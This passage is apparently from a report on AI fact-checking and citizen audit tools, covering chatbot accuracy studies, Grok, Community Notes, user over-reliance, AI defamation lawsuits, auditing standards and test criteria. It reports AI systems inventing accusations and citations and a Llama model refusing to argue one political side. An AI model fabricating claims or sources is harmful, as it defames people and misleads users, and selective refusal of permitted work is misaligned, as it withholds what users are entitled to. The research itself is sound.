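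When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90. They conclude that models mainly lack the right information, rather than the ability to reason about it. The New York case fits this conclusion, but the test is weak evidence for it. Every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the right article and copy the answer. A citizen checking a speech the mayor gave last night will not have such an article to supply.

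These models date from early 2025 or before. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used the newer GPT-5.1 with live web search in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built one chatbot that searched left-leaning news sites and another that searched right-leaning ones, and told both to cite fact-checking sites where possible. In conversations with 705 American adults about political headlines, the chatbots' verdicts were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. This is a big improvement, but professional fact-checkers had already debunked the false headlines, so the answer was often online.

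Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. Trust in true headlines rose by about one point when a chatbot called them true and fell by about one point when it called them false. Trust in false headlines also rose somewhat when a chatbot endorsed them.

He and colleagues describe an experiment, published by DeVerna and colleagues in 2024, in which ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true and its fact-checks didn't necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones. Models have become much more accurate since then, but people still tend to follow them when they are wrong. A group that used a 90% accurate model to check 200 statements by a mayor would publish about 20 wrong verdicts, and many readers would probably believe them.

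### Grok and Community Notes

The largest body of AI fact-checking is on X, where users ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The two chatbots agreed on 53% of the posts they both rated, and on 14% one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

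In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that a later version of the study, with 188 posts, found the two rates nearly equal, at 57.9% and 59.3%. If professional fact-checkers disagree on about two posts in five, any accuracy figure for claim checking depends heavily on whose verdict counts as correct.

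Wack and Warren collected a more recent set of 47,899 requests, from January and February 2026. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. This lack of traceability may be a worse problem for auditing than the errors.

When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts to be true, so people doubted accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. A watchdog group that publishes only the mayor's false statements would therefore miss half of what residents may want to know. It would also misrepresent a mayor who is usually right.

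Recent events are especially difficult to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that Grok still sometimes failed to spot manipulated material, but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. A claim made at last night's council meeting is similarly difficult to check because there may be no independent evidence online yet.

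X also has Community Notes, where volunteers propose short corrections and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. People still filtered its work heavily. In the four main streams of posts it worked through, only about 8% to 11% of the posts it wrote notes for ended up showing one of its notes.

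The ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is accurate. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes by their AI system with 1,332 by people, and raters across the political spectrum rated the AI notes higher on average. They also thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. But when raters criticised a note, they called it incorrect about as often for AI notes (24%) as for human notes (23%).

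The filter also works only if people wait for it. Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect draft note, visible only to some users, about a protest video. Screenshots of the note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it.

AI assistants that use news reports to check claims can also misreport the news. Voronoi reports that in 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of evaluated answers. This result is more than a year old and concerns answers about news rather than verdicts on claims, so it is weak evidence of how often a current tool would misjudge an official's claim.

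### Guessing and abstaining

A checker that lacks evidence should say so, but models differ greatly in how often they do. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this by the firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and the instructions tell the model that it is better to abstain than to give a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is

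wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The rate therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer to questions it can't answer correctly. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in the firm's November 2026 tests.

This doesn't mean that 59% of that model's answers were wrong. Imagine two models that each face 100 questions:

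| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 24 / 40 = 60% |
| Model B | 20 | 24 | 56 | 24 / 80 = 30% |

Both models give 24 wrong answers, but model A has twice the hallucination rate because it answers more questions correctly and the rate is calculated only over the rest. Someone choosing a model also needs to see the number of correct answers.

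The test also measures what models remember, since they get no documents and can't search. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. How often a model guesses on such questions may not predict how accurately it reads a ledger. The hallucination rate becomes relevant when the records don't contain the answer, because the model may then fill the gap from memory. Measuring how often that happens would take a separate test, such as removing the decisive page from a set of records and seeing whether the tool still answers.

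In actual fact-checking, AI systems abstain at widely different rates. Given no outside evidence, Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025). Li and Bakker's system found too little evidence to write a note for 7% of posts, and Grok declined to give a verdict on 2% of the posts in Wack and Warren's data. The claims and the available evidence differed, so these figures don't show which system was best at identifying claims it couldn't judge reliably.

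A tool can also affect what people believe when it declines to give a verdict. When the chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments answered "Unverifiable", trust in false headlines fell. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in one experiment and rose by 0.19 in the other. Some residents may therefore read "we could not verify the mayor's claim" as an accusation, even if the only problem is that the accounts haven't been published yet. A tool can reduce this risk by naming the missing record.

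### Value judgements and political bias

Oz also claimed that New York had made its screening for personal care "more lenient" by accepting problems such as being "easily distracted", a claim that can be checked against records. Rebecca Antar of the Legal Aid Society told the Associated Press that a recent rule change had made the requirements stricter, and that the phrase "easily distracted" does not appear in them. Krepich replied that Oz had been referring to whether the standard was "sufficiently rigorous".

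The claim about rigour is different from the original one, and evidence alone can't settle it, because the answer depends partly on how much one values care at home compared with limiting public spending. A checker should give a verdict on the original words, so that an official can't turn a false statement into an opinion afterwards. On rigour, a tool can supply the rules, the costs and the main arguments, but it should leave the judgement to the reader. A tool that can only answer "true" or "false" will have to present a political opinion as a fact.

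Many tests of political bias in models use questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* summarises several that placed most models left of centre, but points out that the questionnaires were designed for people and don't measure applied work. A model could give left-leaning answers about taxation and still check a tax figure correctly.

Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Earlier studies found the same pattern in the ratings of professional fact-checkers and ordinary people. This doesn't establish bias, because the posts may have differed in accuracy. If 30% of one party's claims are false and 15% of the other's, a perfect checker will rate the first party's claims false twice as often. Wrongly rejecting 10% of one party's true claims but only 2%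 of the other's would be better evidence of bias. Measuring these error rates requires a set of correct verdicts that both parties accept, which is hard to get when even fact-checkers often disagree.

Sources can also introduce a slant. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models with web search tended to cite left-leaning sites with high reliability ratings. They couldn't tell whether this came from the models, the search software or a link between reliability and political leaning among news sites. Balancing the sources by party may not be a good remedy. In He and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot limited to right-leaning news sites recognised 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the one limited to left-leaning sites. But many of the true headlines came from Reuters and the Associated Press, and a different selection might have narrowed the gap.

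A model may also be more likely to argue one side than the other. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, a small version of Llama 3.1 refused to write passages supporting claims about Donald Trump, and readily criticised controversial positions that it wouldn't defend. The final verdicts changed little even when the retrieved evidence differed a lot. However, a tool that shows users the case for and against an official's claim could give them a one-sided account.

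Readers' politics can also affect how they respond to a chatbot's fact-check. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. But when people knew which chatbot had produced a verdict, their response depended on their party for Grok and not for Perplexity. A watchdog group may therefore persuade more people by publishing the records behind a verdict than by citing the chatbot that produced it.

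## Human checking, publication and correction

Publishing the records behind a verdict helps only if people open them and notice when the verdict is wrong. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people rarely open sources and often accept an AI's mistakes even when they have time to think.

### How well people spot a tool's errors

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the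 time, and the accurate one did no better, at 38%.

Someone who asks a civic audit tool about road repair is usually in the second situation, because nobody tells them a week later that the total came from the wrong column. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, since the researchers instructed the assistants to argue for false answers and chose questions that people find hard. But a tool that is right 95% of the time gives its users little reason to doubt it.

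People react to errors they can see. In an experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found that those who saw an AI make more mistakes in diagrams used it less (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). However, a wrong total is usually harder to notice than a bad diagram.

Access to an AI's answer also makes people less willing to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct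 answers from 28% to 10%, while people's confidence more than doubled. Paying ten cents for a right answer and charging ten cents for a wrong one raised accuracy to 17% with the AI and 33% without it.

A reporter who might be sued has more reason to be careful than someone with ten cents at stake. Still, a volunteer who sees a plausible answer on the screen may seldom write "the records don't show this", so the tool should abstain when the records don't support an answer.

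The research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had weak and mixed effects, and that explanations could make people rely more on wrong answers. Describing where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and so did citing sources, probably because citations make answers easier to check. For a budget tool, "This tool sometimes reports the adopted budget instead of actual spending" would therefore be a better warning than a general disclaimer.

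### Whether people open the sources, and what they find

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, which is Google's AI-written summary at the top, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The study counted clicks on only the first three sources. Most searches also have nothing to do with auditing, and someone who suspects an official of lying would probably click more often.

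People don't necessarily look at an answer's sources, even when asked to judge its accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but its click rate was only about 12%. They were highly satisfied with the answers from most of the systems. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the much larger Google study.

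Those who do click may find that the source doesn't support the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces errors through a research system in which one AI agent searches, another takes notes and a third assembles the report. In one example, the note-taking agent invented a whole software procedure, including commands, and cited a real manual that didn't contain them. In another, the system had found the figures in other documents but cited only an OECD report that didn't support them. The second error is less serious, but it could lead a careful checker to reject a correct figure.

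Missing citations are a poor guide to which claims are false. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a fair number of claims in AI answers were based on search results that the answers didn't cite. For ChatGPT, these claims scored almost as well for factual accuracy as properly cited ones. They are still unsuitable for an audit because readers can't trace them to their sources.

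Small models can do much worse. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a research agent small enough to run on a personal device. Even in the best case, an automatic judge found about 42% of the agent's cited claims unsupported. A group might choose such a model to keep a whistleblower's files off the internet, but the group would then have to check every citation.

### What makes a check cheap

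If a figure's source is given as a link to a 900-page PDF, finding the figure could take half an hour. A link that opens the right page with the right line highlighted might cut this to two minutes. The tool in the earlier screening example flagged 585 of 10,000 payments. Checking one figure for each would take about 290 hours with the first kind of link and about 20 with the second. Few volunteers will do 290 hours of checking, which is more than seven weeks of full-time work.

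VoicesView, an AI tool for exploring public comments at city council meetings, applies this idea to video. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues built and tested it in the autumn of 2026 (*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, 2026). A user picks or types an issue, and the tool finds ten relevant comments and summarises them. Each claim in the summary links to a comment's text and to the moment in the recording when the person speaks. Ann Arbor's meetings last well over two hours on average, and each speaker gets three minutes, so a link to the whole recording would be nearly useless.

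The researchers surveyed 72 residents, 24 in Ann Arbor and 48 in Seattle, before they used the tool and again two days later:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that local government hears their own voice | 28% | 46% |
| Agreed that speakers advocate for issues they care about | 49% | 62% |
| Knew what their city lets speakers talk about | 53% | 74% |
| Agreed that speakers can influence the council | 49% | 51% |

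The last result makes sense because the tool doesn't show how the council voted. When the researchers asked what people wanted from a civic AI tool, 23 mentioned information about local issues, 15 wanted accurate or well-sourced claims, and 14 wanted to know what the council decided and whether it followed through. Ten had concerns about AI or set conditions for its use, such as avoiding political slant.

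The study had no comparison group, so some people may have learned the rule because the first survey made them curious about it. The participants were also unusual, since 61% were Democrats and only 4% were Republicans. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so it's unclear whether the links would help residents catch one. Yan and colleagues point out that the speech recognition software could introduce errors, since earlier research found that such systems make more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones. Listening to the recording is the best way to catch those mistakes.

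A link to an exact line can also hide context. If the tool links to the original $400,000 cap in the road contract, a resident may never learn that the council later raised it. The link should therefore open the full document at that line and list any amendments beside it.

### What a reviewer adds

Of the 585 flags, 90 were right and 495 were wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks all of them, keeps 95% of the true ones and removes 90% of the false ones. Then

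true flags kept = 90 × 95% ≈ 86

false flags kept = 495 × 10% ≈ 50

precision = 86 / (86 + 50) ≈ 63%

This is a large improvement on the original 15%, and the reviewer has discarded only four or five real problems. But more than a third of the remaining flags are false. The list is a very good set of leads, but anyone who published it as findings would make about 50 false accusations.

The reviewer may also get tired. If they remove 90% of the false flags in the first half of the list but only 60% in the second half, about 124 false flags will remain and precision will fall to 41%. Spreading the work over several days or people would probably help.

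Better tools can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading summaries is a different task, but a volunteer who has approved 99 good ones in a row may well skim the hundredth. One remedy is to add a few known errors to the summaries and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would also give them the feedback that people needed in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

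A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise precision from 63% to about 94% if the two made their mistakes independently, but they may share assumptions. For example, if a firm bills the town for cleaning in two equal instalments each month, both reviewers might assume that the payments are duplicates. If shared assumptions mean that the second reviewer removes only a third of the remaining false flags, precision will be about 71%. A reviewer who has seen the tool's explanation is especially likely to share its assumptions, so it would be better to show the second reviewer the payments before the explanation.

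### Professional safeguards

Auditors and newspapers have dealt with these problems for a long time. Their safeguards catch different errors, as the road contract shows.

A second reader is good at catching claims that go beyond the evidence. The US Government Auditing Standards, published by the Government Accountability Office, describe one form of this check, called referencing. An experienced auditor who didn't work on the audit checks the facts, figures and dates, and whether the evidence supports the findings. This auditor would probably strike out the unsupported claim that the road firm "overbilled" the town, but would be less likely to discover an amendment that nobody had put in the file.

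The town might catch that error, since it has the amendment. Under the same standards, auditors should obtain the views of the audited body's responsible officials and include them in the report. If officials object to a finding, the auditors must assess the objection, then either change the report or explain why they disagree. Officials can't block publication by staying silent, because the auditors may issue the report without their comments.

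The right of reply in journalism is similar but broader. Reporters normally describe the allegations rather than hand over a draft, and they should contact anyone the story criticises, including the road firm. In the screening example, a clinic could send its two invoices and show that the payments weren't duplicates. Its reply is valuable because it has records that weren't available to the tool or its reviewers. But the clinic also has a motive to mislead, so the reporter should ask for the invoices themselves.

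A group could easily turn the right of reply into a formality by having AI write to 500 contractors on a Friday and publishing its findings on Monday. In a fair request, the group asks about a specific payment, includes the evidence, and gives the contractor enough time to find the paperwork.

A correction log can stop an error from spreading after publication. It should record what was wrong, when the group fixed it and how the error arose. If the tool dropped a minus sign from one refund, the group should check every other refund for the same mistake. A log also lets responders judge a group's record, which matters because an auditor may stop reading complaints after too many false alarms.

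### The 1,547-page spending bill

People can spread errors about a public document quickly without AI. On the evening of 17 December 2024, congressional leaders released a 1,547-page bill to keep the US government funded after 20 December. Elon Musk posted against it more than 100 times the next day, and several of the claims he made or shared were false.

| Claim | What the bill would have done |
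|---|---|
| Congress would get a 40% pay rise | Allowed a cost-of-living adjustment of at most 3.8% |
| $3 billion would go to a football stadium in Washington | Transferred control of the old stadium's site to the city, with no money for a new one |
| The bill would fund "bioweapon labs" | Supported laboratories for research on defending against dangerous germs |

A word search could have settled the stadium claim in minutes. The pay claim was harder to check. The bill would have lifted a freeze on an automatic pay adjustment, and it didn't need to state a percentage because another law sets the formula. The Congressional Research Service put the maximum raise at $6,600 on a salary of $174,000. A civic audit tool with only the bill could have reported that the 40% figure wasn't in it, but it would have needed the other law to give the right number.

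The bill's critics were also right that members of Congress would have got a raise and had very little time to read a long bill full of measures unrelated to keeping the government open. Donald Trump, then president-elect, opposed it too and wanted Congress to deal with the debt limit. The false claims therefore weren't the only cause of the bill's collapse, and nobody can say how much they contributed. But Republican leaders abandoned the bill about a day after its release, and Congress then passed a 118-page replacement without the pay adjustment. Fact-checkers corrected the claims within days, too late to affect the vote.

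### How far corrections travel

Corrections usually work on people who see them. *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

Few people who see a false story also see the correction. In *Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites in the 2016 US Election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) studied Americans' web browsing and found that people who read a false article almost never read the fact-check of it. If 20,000 people see a false story about the road firm and 1,000 of them see the correction, at least 19,000 will have seen only the false version.

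A false accusation can leave some damage to a reputation even after readers accept a correction. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson found that people who read a false accusation against a politician, followed by a correction they believed, still thought less of the politician than people who had never read the accusation. The effect on a contractor falsely accused in a citizen audit could be larger or smaller, but the finding is a strong reason to check accusations before publishing them.

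A group that makes a mistaken accusation should send the correction wherever it sent the accusation. If the accusation went to a mailing list and the town auditor, the correction should too, because neither the list's subscribers nor the auditor is likely to visit the group's correction log. The Government Auditing Standards apply a similar rule to reports that turn out to lack enough evidence. Auditors must notify those who received the report, take it off their website and post a notice that they have removed it.

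### People wrongly accused

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land reports that, according to the company's complaint, former customers said they had learned from Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, and according to an overview by the law firm Haynes Boone, the two sides were still disputing whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

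A German court has gone further and ruled against Google. In January 2026, someone searched for a publishing house's name together with the German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview answered that the publisher was known for dishonest practices such as luring customers into subscriptions. The publisher and its subsidiary said that the AI had mixed them up with unrelated firms. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that their lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, then asked for more information three weeks later. A civic audit tool can at least avoid this problem by providing a complaints address that somebody reads.

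On 28 May the Munich court held Google directly liable and issued an interim injunction. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law usually treats a search engine as an intermediary, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that an AI Overview is different because it composes new statements. It also rejected the argument that users have a duty to verify those statements. That rejection seems sensible, since only about 1% of visits lead to a click on a cited source. The ruling isn't final, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related question in an appeal from another court.

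American courts have not settled the matter. In July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The suit concerns false statements by Google's AI, including accusations of sexual assault, according to a summary in the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026). The decision doesn't mean that Starbuck has won.

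In an earlier case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Fred Riehl, in 2023 that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl checked the claim, found that it was false and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned Riehl about errors and he hadn't believed the claim. The court also found no evidence of negligence or of harm to Walters.

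These suits target AI companies, but a group that publishes an AI's false accusation as its own finding can be sued under ordinary defamation law. In the United States, public officials can win only if they prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Private people and small firms usually have to prove less. So a false claim about a paving firm may carry more legal risk than one about the mayor, and the firm is also less able to answer it in the press. If other courts follow the Munich court, a group that runs a public chatbot might also be liable for answers that none of its staff has read.

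### Scrutinising only opponents

A group can publish only true findings and still give a false overall picture. Suppose two towns, one run by each party, have the same rate of improper payments. If a group screens only the town run by its opponents, it will find real problems there and none in the other town. Residents who see the results may conclude that one party is corrupt and the other is honest. Checking individual findings cannot catch this material omission.

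Partisanship can also affect the review. Suppose the group screens both towns and the tool produces 495 false flags in each. A reviewer who wants to catch the opposing party might remove 70% of the false flags in the town that party runs and 95% in the other. About 149 would remain in the first town and 25 in the second, so the opposing party would face about six times as many false accusations for the same conduct.

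Partisan watchdogs can find real wrongdoing that neutral bodies miss or don't pursue. In 2004 Chris Bell, a Democratic congressman, filed an ethics complaint against Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader, with help from the liberal-leaning group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. The House ethics committee, evenly split between the parties, admonished DeLay on two of the three counts. It also rebuked Bell for exaggerating in the complaint. The committee was right to judge the evidence separately from the motives of the people who brought it.

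A responder can do the same with a complaint from an AI tool, since whether an invoice is missing doesn't depend on who noticed it. Voters comparing two parties need more information. A group could provide it by publishing how it chose which towns to screen, running the same tests on both parties' towns, and reporting how many payments it checked in each, including those where it found nothing wrong. Competing watchdogs can fill some of the gaps, but many small towns have only one group or none.

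## Criteria for testing a civic audit tool

A group that screens both parties' towns in the same way must still decide whether its tool is accurate enough. There seems to be no recognised standard for civic audit tools, so the criteria below are a proposal. They depend on how people use the tool's output, because an error rate that is harmless for one purpose can be dangerous for another.

### Three uses

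A resident who asks a tool to explain the school chapter of a city budget is using it as a reading aid, and she can check the budget itself if an answer looks odd. Her main risk is a material omission, because she probably won't read the pages that the summary skipped. The stakes are higher when a user acts on the answer. For example, a courier who relies on a wrong explanation of a new e-bike rule can be fined.

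Someone will investigate each lead, so most leads can be wrong as long as the correct ones justify the time spent checking every lead. Recall matters a great deal because investigators will rarely look at anything the tool didn't flag.

Published findings need the highest accuracy because they may name a person or a firm and most readers won't check them. The relevant measure is how often findings are right after reviewers have checked them and those named have had a chance to reply. Careful reviewers can therefore make a mediocre tool good enough, but a very good tool may still be inadequate if its reviewers are careless.

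A list of "leads" on a public website with the contractors' names should meet the standard for findings, whatever the group calls it.

### When to publish

Let p be the chance that a finding is right, B the benefit of publishing it if it is true, and H the harm of publishing it if it is false. Publishing is better than staying silent when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H)

| Harm of a false finding, compared with the benefit of a true one | Minimum chance of being right |
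|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

If H is nine times B, one false accusation cancels out the good done by nine true ones. The town auditor's 10% threshold for reading complaints follows from the same rule with lower stakes. A true alarm brought a net gain of nine days' work and a false one wasted a day, so the threshold was 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%.

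Nobody can measure B and H precisely. The group also has a motive to underestimate H, because the group gets the attention from a story while the accused firm suffers the harm from a mistake. Writing down the ratio before running the tool would help, as would asking someone outside the group whether it seems fair.

The wording of a finding affects both how likely it is to be true and how much damage it does if false. "The firm overbilled the town" could ruin a small business, and the ledger doesn't support it. "The town paid $30,000 more than the cap, and we found no council vote approving it" is more likely to be true and would do less damage if false.

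The value of p has to fit the particular finding. Suppose a group requires 90% reliability, and 92 of its last 100 findings were right. Eighty of those findings compared payments with a contract cap, and 79 of them were right (about 99%). The other 20 were suspected duplicates, and only 13 of them were right (65%). The group should publish findings of the first kind and keep checking those of the second. A model's statement that it is "95% confident" can replace such a record only if tests show that the model is right 95% of the time when it gives that figure.

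Publishing and staying silent aren't the only options. With p at 92%, B at 1 and H at 9, publishing at once is worth

0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20

on average. If a phone call to the town clerk would settle the matter, the group could call first and publish only if the finding is true, which is worth 0.92 minus the cost of the call. So even a finding that clears the bar usually deserves another check.

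### What professional auditing adds

The rule sets a threshold but gives no method for judging the evidence behind an individual finding. Professional auditors have such a method, although it relies on judgement rather than percentages.

Under the standards in the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Requirements*, evidence must also be both sufficient and appropriate. It is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the finding is reasonable, and appropriate if it is relevant, valid and reliable. A large volume of evidence doesn't make up for poor quality, which matters when a tool can attach 200 links to a complaint in a few seconds.

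GAO also treats direct inspection as generally more reliable than indirect evidence, original documents as more reliable than copies, and knowledgeable, unbiased third parties as more reliable than the audited body's managers. By this ranking, text that software extracted from a scan is weaker evidence than the scan, and the scan is weaker evidence than a visit to the road. Auditors must consider whether computer-processed data are complete and accurate, even if they extracted the data themselves.

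A full audit finding has four elements, which for the road contract would be:

- criteria, or what should have happened: the town keeps payments under the amended cap of $430,000;
- condition, or what did happen: the town paid $460,000;
- cause: a flood made extra repairs necessary, and nobody asked the council to approve them;
- effect: the town spent $30,000 without authority.

A civic audit tool can often draft the criteria and condition of a finding from documents. The cause is seldom in a ledger, and a model may invent one, such as overbilling, when it drafts a complete finding. GAO requires only the elements that the audit's objectives call for, so a group can reasonably report an overrun and say that it doesn't know the cause.

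If the evidence has serious gaps, GAO suggests looking for independent corroboration, narrowing the question or describing the limitation. Auditors can also report the limitation as a finding. For example, a group that can't find a contract's amendments could report that the town hasn't published them, which may be as useful to residents as a figure for the cost overrun.

Materiality helps to decide which errors matter. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the international standard for national audit offices, defines something as material if knowing it would probably influence the decisions of the people the audit is for. Size is only one consideration, so a $3,000 payment to the mayor's brother may matter a lot because of who received it, even though a $3,000 mistake is trivial in a city's total budget. IDI's *Financial Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook*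 (2025), a guide for public audit offices, sets out separate materiality calculations for the accounts as a whole and for classes of transactions. A civic group could likewise set a lower threshold for, say, councillors' expenses than for road building.

INTOSAI also distinguishes two levels of assurance, which could prevent many false all-clears. With reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, an auditor states that the accounts do or don't comply. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that the procedures performed revealed no problem. A tool that finds nothing wrong should use the second form, such as "We compared these five payments with the original contract and found no overrun," rather than report that the town's spending is clean.

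Several parts of professional auditing don't transfer to citizen audits. National audit offices have a legal mandate, and some are courts with authority over officials. They agree on access to data with the audited body at the start, whereas a watchdog group usually has only what the town publishes or releases. Such a group can almost never give reasonable assurance about a town's accounts as a whole. A partisan group can't claim an auditor's independence, though it can publish its methods. Auditing standards are written for trained people who use professional judgement, so they contain no acceptable error rate for a machine.

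Under INTOSAI's principles, an audit office that relies on outside experts remains solely responsible for its report. A citizen group that relies on a language model should accept the same responsibility. It should keep the records, question, model version and output so that an experienced outsider could follow how it reached a finding.

### What to measure in each task

The same eight measures can cover all four tasks, but the tests differ:

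| Measure | Explaining a law | Answering a budget question | Screening payments | Checking a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted errors | Compare each statement with the bill and the law it amends | Compare the figure, year, unit and column with the answer key | Weight each false flag by the harm it could do | Count false accusations and false all-clears separately |
| Material omissions | Count the experts' key points that are missing | Look for missing notes, such as "planned, not spent" | Look for missing refunds or contract amendments | Look for missing years, definitions or context |
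| Precision at the responder's capacity | Not applicable | Not applicable | If the auditor can check 50 flags, count the real problems in the top 50 | If a reporter can check 20 claims, count the false ones in the top 20 |
| Recall on planted problems | Add an exception to a copy of a bill | Change a total so that it no longer matches its rows | Add duplicate payments to a copy of the ledger | Mix altered claims with true ones |
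| Traceability | Does the link open the right clause? | Does it open the right cell and show the calculation? | Does it open the invoice and the contract? | Does it open evidence independent of the speaker? |
| Abstention | Remove the law that the bill amends | Remove the year in question | Remove the contract amendments | Remove the decisive accounts |
| Equal treatment of parties | Swap the sponsor's party | Swap the mayor's party | Swap the party in office | Swap the speaker's party |
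| Stability | Compare the key points across runs | Compare the figures across runs | Compare the top 50 flags across runs | Compare the verdicts across runs |

Severity weights stop a tool from earning a good score by getting unimportant things right. A group might give 10 penalty points to an error that accuses someone wrongly or reverses the main conclusion, 3 to a material error in a detail, and 1 to a small slip. If, in 100 answers each, tool A makes 12 small slips and tool B makes two false accusations, A gets 12 penalty points and B gets 20. A plain count of errors would have favoured B, with 2 errors to A's 12. The weights are a matter of opinion, so the group should fix them before it sees any results.

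The test of equal treatment uses pairs of records that are identical except for the party, because real politicians may also differ in how honest they are. If a tool describes the same overspend as "unauthorised" under one party's mayor and "an emergency measure" under the other's, the party label is the likely reason. Running each version a few times would rule out random variation.

To test stability, the group should ask each question about five times, then repeat the whole test whenever the developer changes the model, the search software or the instructions. Providers can update a model without changing its displayed name, so a short monthly rerun is also sensible.

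### Building a realistic test

The test records should come from the governments that people will use the tool to audit. A tool that reads federal spreadsheets accurately may fail on a county's crooked scans. The test should also cover the whole process, including extraction and human review, because even a strong model can't recover a payment that the scanning software dropped.

Two subject experts should write the answer key separately and then settle their differences. The key should state which column and year count as correct for a budget question, and list the points that a fair summary of a bill has to include. Some questions should have no answer in the records, so the tool should abstain. If the experts can't agree on an answer, the tool should explain the disagreement rather than pick a side.

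The group should keep some test cases hidden from the tool's developers. Developers who can see these cases may adjust the tool to pass them, even without meaning to, and a model may have seen published test questions in its training data.

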